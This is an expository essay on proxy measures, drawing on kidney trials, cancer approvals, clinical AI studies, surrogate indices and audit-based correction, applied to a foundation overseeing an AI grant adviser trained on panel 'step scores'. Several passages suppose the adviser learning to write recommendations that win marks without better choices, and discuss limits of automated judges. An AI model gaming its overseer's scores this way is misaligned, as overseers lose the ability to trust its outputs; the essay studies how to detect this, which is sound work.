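Chronic kidney disease can take 10 to 20 years to destroy a patient's kidneys, so trials in its early stages can rarely wait for kidney failure. Researchers instead track the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. The speed at which GFR falls is called its slope. Taylor and colleagues describe an analysis of 66 randomised trials. The analysis compared each treatment's effect on the slope with its effect on patients' risk of kidney failure or something close to it.

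Each trial is one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much the treatment slowed the fall in kidney function, and the vertical axis shows how much it changed the rate of bad outcomes. The researchers fit a line through the points. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in the effect on outcomes that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, where a treatment's effect on the proxy doesn't help predict its effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts that effect exactly. For the slope of kidney function over three years, the R² was 0.97, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.00. The correlation of 0.85 that German assessors treat as high corresponds to an R² of 0.85², or about 0.72.

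A high R² does not mean that every improvement in the proxy is worth having. The line in the kidney trials was roughly:

log(hazard ratio) = −0.04 − 0.35 × improvement in slope

The hazard ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes with and without the treatment. The improvement in slope is measured in millilitres per minute, per year, for a body of standard size. If a new drug improves the slope by 0.2, the line predicts a hazard ratio of 0.90, or 10% fewer bad outcomes in a given time. Any prediction for a new trial has a margin of error. If the margin were 0.15 either way on the log scale (an invented figure), the true effect could lie anywhere between 23% fewer bad outcomes and 4% more. With that margin, the improvement would have to exceed about 0.31, called the surrogate threshold effect, before the whole range showed a benefit.

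The kidney result is impressive, but two details weaken it slightly. In the main analysis, the outcome included a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to estimate GFR, so part of the outcome was another reading of the proxy. With a stricter outcome, limited to dialysis, a transplant or a GFR below 15, R² fell to 0.92 and its plausible range widened to between 0.56 and 0.99. The result also depended on how the researchers summarised the proxy. Many treatments cause a sudden change in GFR at the start. When the researchers excluded this change and used only the later slope, R² in the main analysis was 0.55, well below the German threshold. The foundation faces a similar choice between averaging the panel's marks and taking the lowest, and one version of S might pass where the other fails.

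Kidney function also has an advantage over most proxies, because no patient can reach kidney failure without a fall in GFR. Good arguments lack this advantage as a proxy for a research project's success, since a badly argued project can still succeed.

Some researchers try to validate a proxy inside a single trial by estimating how much of the treatment's effect passes through it. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) did this for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They used a trial of a drug that had shown no benefit, and found little sign that the drug affected memory through amyloid. But their margins of error varied in width by a factor of up to 17, depending on which reasonable measures and adjustments they chose. A foundation with one completed comparison could likewise get a vague or precise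 answer depending on its method, so it should choose the method before it sees the results.

### Valid for one kind of treatment

Even a good proxy may work only for certain treatments. LDL cholesterol, for example, predicts the benefit of statins better than that of fibrates. Each drug has other effects that a cholesterol reading does not measure, so if a statin and a fibrate lowered LDL by the same amount, a doctor could not assume that they would save the same number of lives.

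Regulators handle this partly by listing proxies with the drugs they apply to. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists blood pressure as a proxy for treatments of high blood pressure and kidney function for treatments of chronic kidney disease, whatever the drug's mechanism. Most other entries name a type of drug. The agency still decides case by case, and a proxy that suits one drug's development may not suit another's.

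Its rule for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is especially relevant to AI. The agency accepts bone density as the main proxy when a drug is tested in men, or in patients whose bones steroids have weakened, but only after the drug's maker has shown that it prevents new spinal fractures, which are close to the real outcome, in women past the menopause. The foundation could adopt a similar rule. If a particular change to training had raised both step scores and real success on three-year engineering projects, the foundation would have some basis for using step scores alone to check the same change in a related field, but much less for trusting them after a different change.

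Evidence of failure in one setting may not apply to others either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide for patients who have had a heart attack and have weak hearts. It objects that doctors also avoided the drug in many other heart conditions that the arrhythmia trial did not cover. Similarly, a step score that misleads after one kind of training could still be useful after another.

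### Cancer drugs and provisional approval

Cancer proxies have done much worse than kidney function. Cancer trials often report how many tumours shrink or how long patients live before their cancer grows (progression-free survival). *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* reviewed 15 FDA analyses from 2005 to 2022, and only one showed a strong correlation between a proxy and how long patients lived. Most of the analyses had limited data, and 13 used only trials that companies had submitted to the agency, so a few of the other proxies may be good but not yet tested well enough. Still, doctors and companies had been relying on many of these measures without strong trial-level evidence.

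A proxy can also improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, the American Association for Cancer Research's account of a workshop it held with the FDA, describes the BELLINI trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients who took the drug venetoclax with their standard treatment responded more often, were less likely to have remaining cancer cells that sensitive tests could detect, and went longer before the disease advanced. But more of them died, and the FDA suspended recruitment. All three proxies improved in this example of the surrogate paradox, so a foundation shouldn't take much comfort from several early measures improving together.

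Despite this, the FDA later agreed that companies could use one of those proxies, the absence of detectable cancer cells, to seek accelerated approval for myeloma drugs. The two decisions are more consistent than they seem, because accelerated approval is provisional. Under American law, a proxy "known to predict" a benefit to patients can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious disease, but the company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Regulators approved the first AIDS drugs this way, because the drugs raised counts of the immune cells that the virus destroys.

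Confirmation that a drug helps patients often comes late or never. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), by Ian Liu and colleagues, counted 129 accelerated approvals for particular uses of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, according to Cancer Health. Later trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of the 46 approvals that were more than five years old. The other 26 were not all shown to be useless, since a trial can be unfinished or too small, but patients had been taking those drugs for at least five years without anyone having shown that they helped. Of the 48 uses that the FDA had moved to ordinary approval, only 19 were approved on evidence of longer survival, and the rest again relied on proxies.

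If a confirmatory trial does not show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the proxy for that use and leaves it out of its table of accepted proxies, which it aims to revise every six months. In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, who directed the agency's drug centre, announced a broader review of past accelerated approvals, in cancer and other diseases. The FDA would compare the proxies with what happened to patients, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). Tidmarsh also asked companies to avoid trials in which patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug, because switching can hide its effect on survival.

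The foundation would have the same problem if it moved every decision to a newly trained adviser as soon as step scores rose. It would have no decisions left from the old adviser to compare with when the ten-year results arrived.

### Rating how clinicians work

Drug trials use measurements of the patient's body as proxies, whereas a step score judges somebody's work. Medicine has experience with such judgements too. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian separated the structure of care (staff, buildings, equipment) from its process (what clinicians do) and its outcome (what happens to the patient). He regarded outcomes as the final test of quality, but knew they depend on much besides care and can take decades to appear. His process and outcome correspond closely to S and Y.

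In 2006, Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow compared how often 3,657 American hospitals reported following ten recommended practices, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients, with the hospitals' death rates. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile for following the practices had a one-year death rate about 1.2 percentage points lower than hospitals at the 25th. For heart failure, the difference was at most about 0.2 points. Trials had already shown that several of these practices save lives, so the weak link does not mean they are ineffective. Most hospitals already followed the simpler practices most of the time, and a checklist covers only a small part of what keeps a patient alive. If the foundation's panel marks only what is easy to verify, its marks could also be only weakly related to outcomes.

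Richer judgements of skill can predict patients' outcomes better. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked 20 Michigan surgeons each to submit a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications, compared with 5.2% for the highest-rated quarter, and more of them died.

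This is among the best evidence that experts can recognise who gets good results by watching the process. The raters saw the work itself rather than a description of it, they knew the operation well, and nobody was rewarding the surgeons for high ratings. But a quarter of the 20 surgeons is only five people, and the better-rated surgeons also tended to have more practice. The study is evidence that surgeons with higher ratings tend to get better results, but it can't show the training-level claim that coaching a surgeon to earn higher ratings would reduce complications.

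### When an AI system advises the clinician

Three recent studies come closer to testing that claim because each changed how clinicians worked, by giving them advice from a language model, and then measured both ratings and patient outcomes.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Half the clinicians had a tool that read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Those clinicians had to acknowledge each red signal. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool.

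*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same company's clinics whose main measure was patients' outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later, and independent doctors judged whether treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care.

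The third study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving advice from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient separately, treated the patient, and rated both plans without being told which was the revised one. For 59 patients, academic doctors who had never met the patient also rated the two plans from the written notes.

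| Study | Ratings based on written notes | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Diagnostic errors 16% lower, treatment errors 13% lower | Still unwell after eight days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without (could easily be chance) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (no significant difference) |
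| Abaluck and colleagues | Plans with any error down 16 percentage points | For the same 59 patients, physicians who had seen them put the fall at 4 points (could easily be chance) |

In all three, people who read the notes saw a clear improvement, but evidence from closer to the patient showed little or none. One explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. At Penda, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and rated errors fell most, by 32%, in how they recorded the patient's history. Penda's managers also put clinicians under some pressure to clear the model's red signals, by coaching them on how often they left one unresolved and telling them how they ranked among their colleagues.

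Korom and colleagues also tried using language models as raters. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% according to one model's ratings and 19.1% according to another's, compared with 12.7% according to the doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the larger falls may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it, because a language model had also been grading the notes during the visits. But they point out that the models agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. Agreement between doctors was only fair, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

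The other explanation is that patients did benefit, but by too little for these studies to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, their estimate favoured the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. In the earlier study, rated treatment errors fell by 13%. A trial would need about 85,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the same percentage fall in treatment failures, and more to allow for patients who share a clinician. The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it gives no good reason to believe that better ratings leave patients no better off.

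Patients' reports are also an imperfect standard. At Penda, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the raters thought they had been given unsuitable medicine (7.9% against 12.3%). Many people want a prescription and are content once they have one. An outcome that arrives within days may be another proxy, and sometimes a worse one than an expert's reading of the notes.

The Nigerian study is harder to explain by small numbers alone, because both sets of doctors rated the same plans for the same patients. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected the extra treatment that the model recommended to do far more good than the physicians who saw the patients did. The academics had more training and may have been right about long-term risks, but the physicians had met the patients and may have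 had a better idea of who would keep taking the pills. Nobody followed the patients long enough to learn which group's estimates were more accurate.

Laboratory tests provided a partial check for three common conditions. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not identify more of the patients who had these conditions. The health workers said the advice had improved care in 95% of cases. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

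Like the academic doctors, the foundation's panel judges from a written account, so it cannot notice a fact that the adviser missed or left out. The Nigerian design suggests a remedy that doesn't require a ten-year wait. The foundation could have some grant officers study a random sample of proposals from scratch, talk to the research teams and reach their own view before they see the adviser's reasoning. If the panel's marks rise after training but these officers notice no improvement, the foundation should suspect that the adviser has mainly learned to write better recommendations.

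### How far the comparison with AI goes

Accelerated approval is probably the most useful practice for the foundation to copy. The foundation could use an adviser trained on step scores provisionally, set a date for checking real outcomes, and leave a random share of decisions with the old adviser so the two can be compared fairly. The cancer record suggests writing down in advance what happens if the date passes without an answer.

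The foundation can't copy medicine's stock of completed trials. Taylor and colleagues call validation a "chicken-and-egg problem" because a new treatment lacks the long-term results needed to validate a proxy, and that lack is why anyone wants the proxy. Medicine deals with this by using results from older drugs of the same class, but step scores on slow tasks have no older class to draw on. If the foundation split its 20 grants a year between two versions of its adviser, it would need 66 years to start as many comparisons as the kidney researchers had, and another ten to finish the last. With a success rate of one in twenty, each comparison would measure the difference between the versions with a typical error of about 10 percentage points, twice the success rate. Many funders would have to pool their results, as the kidney researchers did, and each would have to make far more grants under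 each version.

Pooling would work only if the systems were similar enough to count as one class. Flecainide has been the same molecule since 1987, so the results of a trial that ends years later still apply to the drug doctors prescribe. But AI developers replace their models within months. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply to one version of one model and that newer versions may do better. By the end of a ten-year trial of the foundation's adviser, nobody would have used the tested system for most of a decade. The foundation would have to decide whether that system's successors, trained differently and on different marks, still belonged to the same class.

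## Can early results be combined to predict long-run effects?

Two years after making a grant, the foundation will know whether the team has published a first result and whether other laboratories have asked for its materials, but not whether other researchers will come to rely on the project's findings. Each early result is a weak predictor on its own. Economists and technology companies combine early results like these into a surrogate index, a single prediction of the long-run outcome.

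### Building the index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method, which uses two sets of data. Historical records show early results and final outcomes for past cases. A new experiment shows which cases received the treatment and what their early results were, but its final outcomes have not happened yet. For the foundation, the treatment would be a newly trained adviser, used for a random half of its funding decisions. Here S stands for all the early measures together, which can include the step score, and X stands for background facts known beforehand, such as the field of research.

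1. In the historical records, learn how the average outcome depends on the early measures and the background: index = E[Y | S, X].
2. Use this formula to predict the outcome of every case in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the foundation's old grants produce this formula:

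chance of success = 1% + 6% if the team published within two years + 4% if another laboratory asked for materials

Under the old adviser, 50% of projects publish in time and 20% receive a request. Under the new one, 60% publish in time and 25% receive a request. The predicted chance of success rises from 4.8% to 5.6%. The weights, 6% for publishing in time and 4% for receiving a request, come from past grants, not from anyone's opinion about which early result matters more.

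The estimate is right if unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability all hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same background, nothing related to the outcome influenced who got the treatment, which random assignment guarantees. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the early measures and the background together. Comparability must hold between the historical records and the new experiment.

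Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each may capture a different route to the outcome. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a company uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases well if past advertisements were informative, but a clickbait advertisement earns clicks from people who will never buy. If the company also measures how long visitors stay on the site, its prediction error will probably be smaller.

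The foundation could not check these assumptions with the data the method uses, because the historical records lack the new treatment and the experiment lacks the outcomes. Athey and colleagues proved that when nobody observes treatment and outcome together, any data would be consistent with the assumptions. If the foundation dropped the surrogacy assumption and the outcome could take any value, the data could not rule out any effect, however large or harmful.

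### Two job-training programmes

Researchers can test the method on old experiments by hiding the outcomes and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with a late-1980s job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1.2. The researchers hid Riverside's long-run outcomes and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

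| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 (0.7) |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. A forecast that assumed the early effect would last would have been almost twice the true gain. The index was also more precise than the full experiment, because it excludes changes in employment that the early measures don't predict. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in the standard error, though their detailed results show a fall of about half, from 1.2 to 0.6.

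The first row shows that a precise estimate can be badly wrong. After one quarter, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year outcomes. They also used those outcomes to test the assumptions directly. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed but comparability failed. The estimate was still good, which is encouraging, but someone without the outcomes could not have known that the failure was harmless.

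The index was less accurate for a second programme, Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young Americans. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, split the participants at random into a historical sample and an experimental one, so the two were comparable by design. Using earnings and employment in the second and third years, the index predicted that the programme would raise weekly earnings in the fourth year by about $7, while the experimental estimate was about $15.

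Hung and Chen think the reason is that trainees gave up some early earnings while they studied. Low early earnings often indicate lower ability and poorer prospects in the general population, so this temporary loss lowered the index's estimate of the programme's benefit. The researchers used two other facts about each person to adjust for hidden ability and got an estimate of about $16, but its standard error was more than twice as large. The foundation's index could be wrong in the same way about an adviser that learned to choose ambitious projects. If such projects publish late, and late publication usually means trouble, the adviser would score lower on the index even though it was choosing better research.

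### What 95% agreement means

Netflix tests changes to its recommendations on random groups of members. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked whether two weeks of data would have led to the same decisions as two months. They used 1,098 test groups from 200 experiments. Their index predicted the two-month average of a measure from its values in the first 14 days. It led to the same statistical conclusion as the two-month result about 95% of the time.

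The 95% figure makes the method look better than it is, because about 79% of the two-month results were not statistically significant. Always answering "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time without ever finding an improvement. The 95% may also be slightly too high, because the index found no clear effect in about 86.5% of cases and so must have disagreed with the two-month results in at least 7.5%.

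The figures for launches are more useful. Suppose Netflix launches every change with a significant positive result. The index had 79% precision, meaning that 79% of the changes it selected also qualified for launch on their two-month results. It had 65% recall, meaning that it selected 65 of every 100 changes that qualified on their two-month results. It would have missed the other 35 and added about 17 that did not qualify. None of the added changes was clearly harmful at two months, and some of the disagreements may be errors in the two-month results, which are noisy too.

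The researchers argue that Netflix would still gain from shorter tests, since it could run about 53% more of them to make up for the improvements they miss. That is reasonable for a company with plenty of ideas and millions of members, but a foundation that makes 20 grants a year can't make up for missed improvements that way.

The Netflix and California tests also had the advantage that their early data were part of the outcome, making up 14 of the 63 days at Netflix and six of the 36 quarters in California. Step scores lack this advantage because a panel's score for an argument is not part of what happens to the research ten years later.

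### Nine development trials

Tests in developing countries come closer to the foundation's problem because the outcomes took 5 to 20 years to arrive. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) reanalysed nine randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. They hid the long-run outcomes and built the index in ten ways.

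All ten versions underestimated the benefits on average. The programmes improved outcomes by an average of 0.105 standard deviations, and the index typically fell about 0.057 short, so it found a little less than half the true effect. Not every version's shortfall was statistically significant. The index's estimates were again precise despite being inaccurate, with standard errors averaging 52% of those in the full trials.

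Bernard and colleagues think the main cause is missing pathways. Deworming might raise a child's adult income through better schooling, which the early surveys measured, and through better social skills, which they did not. The index would include only the gain from schooling. The formula also tends to pull predictions towards the average, which shrinks the predicted difference between treated and untreated people.

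They found no sign that an index was less biased when it predicted individual outcomes better. This matters for step scores because attempt-level and training-level association can differ in the same way. A formula can predict success well from facts that the adviser's training does not change, and so reveal little about the training's effect.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That advice is hard to extend to AI, because the bound holds only if the unmeasured pathways push the effect in the same direction as the measured ones, as they plausibly do when a charity gives a poor family money. Training an adviser to earn high marks can improve what the panel measures while damaging other outcomes, and the index would then overstate the true effect.

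### When long-run effects change sign

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a daylong workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that effects often change in size between the short run and the long run but seldom change direction. They also agreed that an elaborate index of early results often predicts the long-run effect no better than the early value of the outcome itself.

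They named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. The published cases about quality are the most relevant to an adviser:

- Facebook showed some users only the more relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more than the control group after a year.
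- Facebook weakened the quality rules in some users' feeds, including its rules against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

In each case, material that attracted people without satisfying them scored well on the early measure. A research proposal can do the same if it wins early attention with an exciting claim that later turns out to be wrong.

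The participants' reassurance about reversals is also based on a biased sample. Platforms usually stop an experiment early if it goes very badly, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

### Learning from past experiments

The workshop participants preferred to learn the relation between early and late results from past experiments rather than from observing users. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain why with the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more now and are also more likely to keep subscribing. An index learned from ordinary users will therefore exaggerate how much a change that increases viewing helps keep subscribers. It can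 even predict a gain in subscribers when the change causes a loss, if the change increases viewing among people who would have stayed anyway and slightly puts off people who might leave.

Past experiments avoid this problem because random assignment gives both groups the same amount of free time on average. If a change increased viewing, the company can check whether subscriptions rose too. By comparing many such changes, it learns what tends to happen to subscriptions when it raises viewing.

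This approach can mislead when one group happens to contain keener users, because its early and late results will both look better even if the treatment did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that researchers can reshuffle the groups at random, so that no real effect exists, and still find a strong relation between the early and late "effects". One remedy is to split each experiment in two and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, instead estimate the noise and remove it before choosing how to weight the early measures.

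Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, applied the idea to 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, where they found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail. They predicted an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, using the past experiments whose early effects were most similar. This avoids the surrogacy assumption. But each experiment counts as a single observation, even if it has thousands of users, so a company needs at least as many experiments as early measurements, and usually far more.

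The past experiments must also resemble the new one. Workshop participants warned that an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to rankings. One participant described how a team can make an index unreliable by optimizing for it. Suppose engagement on day 7 has always predicted engagement on day 60. If the team starts sending users a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict engagement on day 60 as it did before.

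An index of early results can remain useful even when decisions are optimised for it. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of revenue and reading habits to decide which subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. Their choices did about as well as those based on actual long-run revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had little statistical power. The newspaper was choosing among a handful of fixed offers, which left little room to exploit flaws in the index. Training an AI system leaves more room because it searches a vastly larger range of behaviour.

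### Training runs as experiments

For AI, the early measures would be step scores and early results, and each change in training would count as one experiment. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses the similar problem of whether a company can launch a change to an AI product because it raised an internal test score, without trying it on users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold within every experiment even when the effect on the score does not predict whether a change helps. This can happen if higher scores go with better outcomes in some experiments and worse outcomes in others.

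In Schultzberg's worked example, a company has records of 200 past changes to a customer-support assistant. Effects on the test score explain 60% of the variation in effects on the share of problems solved, though without correcting for noise the figure would be 24%. If the company accepts a 5% risk of error, his formula allows it to decide on the score alone only when a change raises the score by about 3.8 points or more, in which case it launches the change, or lowers it by about 3.9 or more, in which case it rejects it. Around nine in ten changes fall in between and still need a test on users. When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 real experiments from the media site Upworthy, the relation was so weak that every change needed a test on users.

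The foundation could do the same with changes to its adviser's training, but it would have to wait ten years for the outcomes of each change.

With a step score and three early results, the foundation would need to follow up at least four changes in training to calculate the weights, and more to test them. Suppose it fixes the weights in advance and only wants to know how closely the index tracks success. If the true correlation is 0.77, which matches Schultzberg's 60%, five changes would leave a plausible range of about −0.34 to 0.98, so the foundation could not be confident that the index pointed in the right direction. Twenty changes would narrow the range to between 0.51 and 0.91, and 200 to between 0.71 and 0.82.

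These ranges assume that the foundation knows exactly how each change affects success. With a success rate of one in twenty, it would need about 240 grants under each of two versions to measure the difference to within a typical error of 2 percentage points. One comparison would therefore take about 480 grants, which is 24 years of its grantmaking, and twenty comparisons would take about 9,600.

Almost no evidence on this scale exists, even where experiments are easy to run. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, yet few have enough long ones to learn a good index. AI developers replace their models within months anyway and have little reason to keep using a version with disappointing early results, although the foundation would need that version's outcomes as much as those of the successful versions.

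Developers could get early measures faster by having an AI model predict them, but this adds another assumption. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that the model's predictions must stand in for the real short-run results, which must in turn stand in for the long-run outcome. A step score from an automated overseer has the same weakness if the only evidence for it is its agreement with a human panel.

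The foundation can still use an index to check its adviser, as long as it doesn't reward the adviser for scoring well on it. Rewarding two-year results would turn process-based oversight into outcome-based oversight with a poor measure of the outcome, and the adviser would learn to prefer projects that publish quickly. Even an index used only as a check needs to be compared with some real outcomes. The workshop participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but they thought a company could learn a great deal from just a few. The foundation cannot learn how to weight its early measures from one long comparison between two advisers, but if the comparison is large enough, it can reveal that an index already in use is badly wrong.

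## How much can a few real outcomes establish?

A foundation that cannot obtain every outcome may still be able to pay for some. In a partial outcome check, it obtains the real outcomes for a chosen sample of cases and uses them to correct the scores of the rest. What it can learn depends on the number of outcomes and, even more, on how it chose the sample.

### Correcting scores with a random audit

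Suppose the adviser has made 10,000 recommendations, each to build on a particular published result. The overseer reads the reasoning and passes 8,000 of them. To learn whether a recommendation was sound, the foundation has to pay a laboratory to repeat the original experiment, and it can afford 200 repetitions. It picks the 200 at random, with these results:

| | Result held up | Result failed |
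|---|---|---|
| Overseer passed it | 128 (64%) | 32 (16%) |
| Overseer rejected it | 8 (4%) | 32 (16%) |

The overseer's pass rate of 80% is too optimistic. It wrongly passed 16% of the audited recommendations and wrongly rejected 4%, so it overstated success by 12 percentage points, and the corrected success rate is 68%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this kind of correction for predictions from any source. With S = 1 for a pass and S = 0 for a rejection, it is:

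estimated success rate = average of S over all cases + average of (Y − S) in the audited sample

If the audit is random, this estimate is right on average however poor the overseer is, and the foundation doesn't need to know why the overseer errs. The standard error is about 3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 74%. Scoring another million recommendations would hardly narrow that range, because the precision comes almost entirely from the 200 audits.

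The audits alone also give 68%, since 136 of the 200 results held up. The 10,000 scores help only by revealing when the audited sample is unusual. In this example, 80% of passed recommendations succeed and 20% of rejected ones do. If the random sample had happened to contain 84% passes, the audits alone would have overstated success by about 2.4 points. The original method would have subtracted 4 points, which is too much. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ to control the size of the adjustment:

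estimate = success rate among audited cases + λ × (pass rate over all cases − pass rate among audited cases)

A weight of 0 ignores the scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original method, which can be less precise than the audits alone when the scores are poor. The best weight here, about 0.6, reduces the standard error from 3.3 points for the audits alone to 2.8.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the scores are worth. If n is the number of audits, N the number of scored cases and ρ the correlation between scores and outcomes, then:

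effective number of audits = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

In the example, ρ² is about 0.26, so the 10,000 step scores make the 200 audits as informative as about 270 at best, saving the foundation roughly 70 experiments. Arawjo's simulations suggest that an automated judge is worth using once ρ² reaches 0.4, where it adds the equivalent of about 50% more audits, and is too poor to use below 0.2. This overseer falls between those thresholds. The foundation should also account for the correlation when planning its audits. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as real labels collect too few real ones.

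### The factor-of-two limit

Scores help least when the system is at least as capable as its overseer, which is also when oversight is most needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is right no more often than the system it judges, the squared correlation between its scores and the real labels (ρ²) cannot exceed 0.5. With random audits, even unlimited scores can then at most double the effective number of real labels.

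For example, suppose the adviser and the overseer are each right 90% of the time. In every 100 recommendations, the most useful overseer of this accuracy would catch all 10 failures and wrongly reject 10 sound recommendations. Half of its rejections would be wrong, and its scores would make each audit only as informative as about 1.8 audits without them.

The overseer in the table is right 80% of the time and the adviser only 68%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. Even so, the overseer's scores multiply the effective number of audits by only about 1.35. Dorner and colleagues also give a looser limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system it judges. Here ε = 20/32, so the limit is 3.2. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

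The theorem compares the judge's accuracy at judging with the system's accuracy at the task. If judging is much easier than doing the task, a weaker overseer can still judge more accurately than the system performs, and the gain can exceed a factor of two. Process-based oversight also relies on the hope that judging is easier, so the limit doesn't mean it must fail. The foundation would have to show, with real outcomes, that its panel judges research proposals more accurately than the adviser picks them.

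A high rate of agreement with real outcomes does not show that an overseer is informative. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, an overseer that passes everything is also right 90% of the time but gives no information. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that agrees with the truth in a share r of cases can overstate or understate the success rate by as much as 1 − r. At 90% agreement, the foundation could therefore be sure of ranking two advisers correctly from raw scores only if their true success rates differed by more than 20 points.

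A judge can even rank systems in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and several new systems are right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where it is wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so the best system gets the lowest score. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, badly distorted the ranking when it judged Claude Sonnet and artificially improved versions of it.

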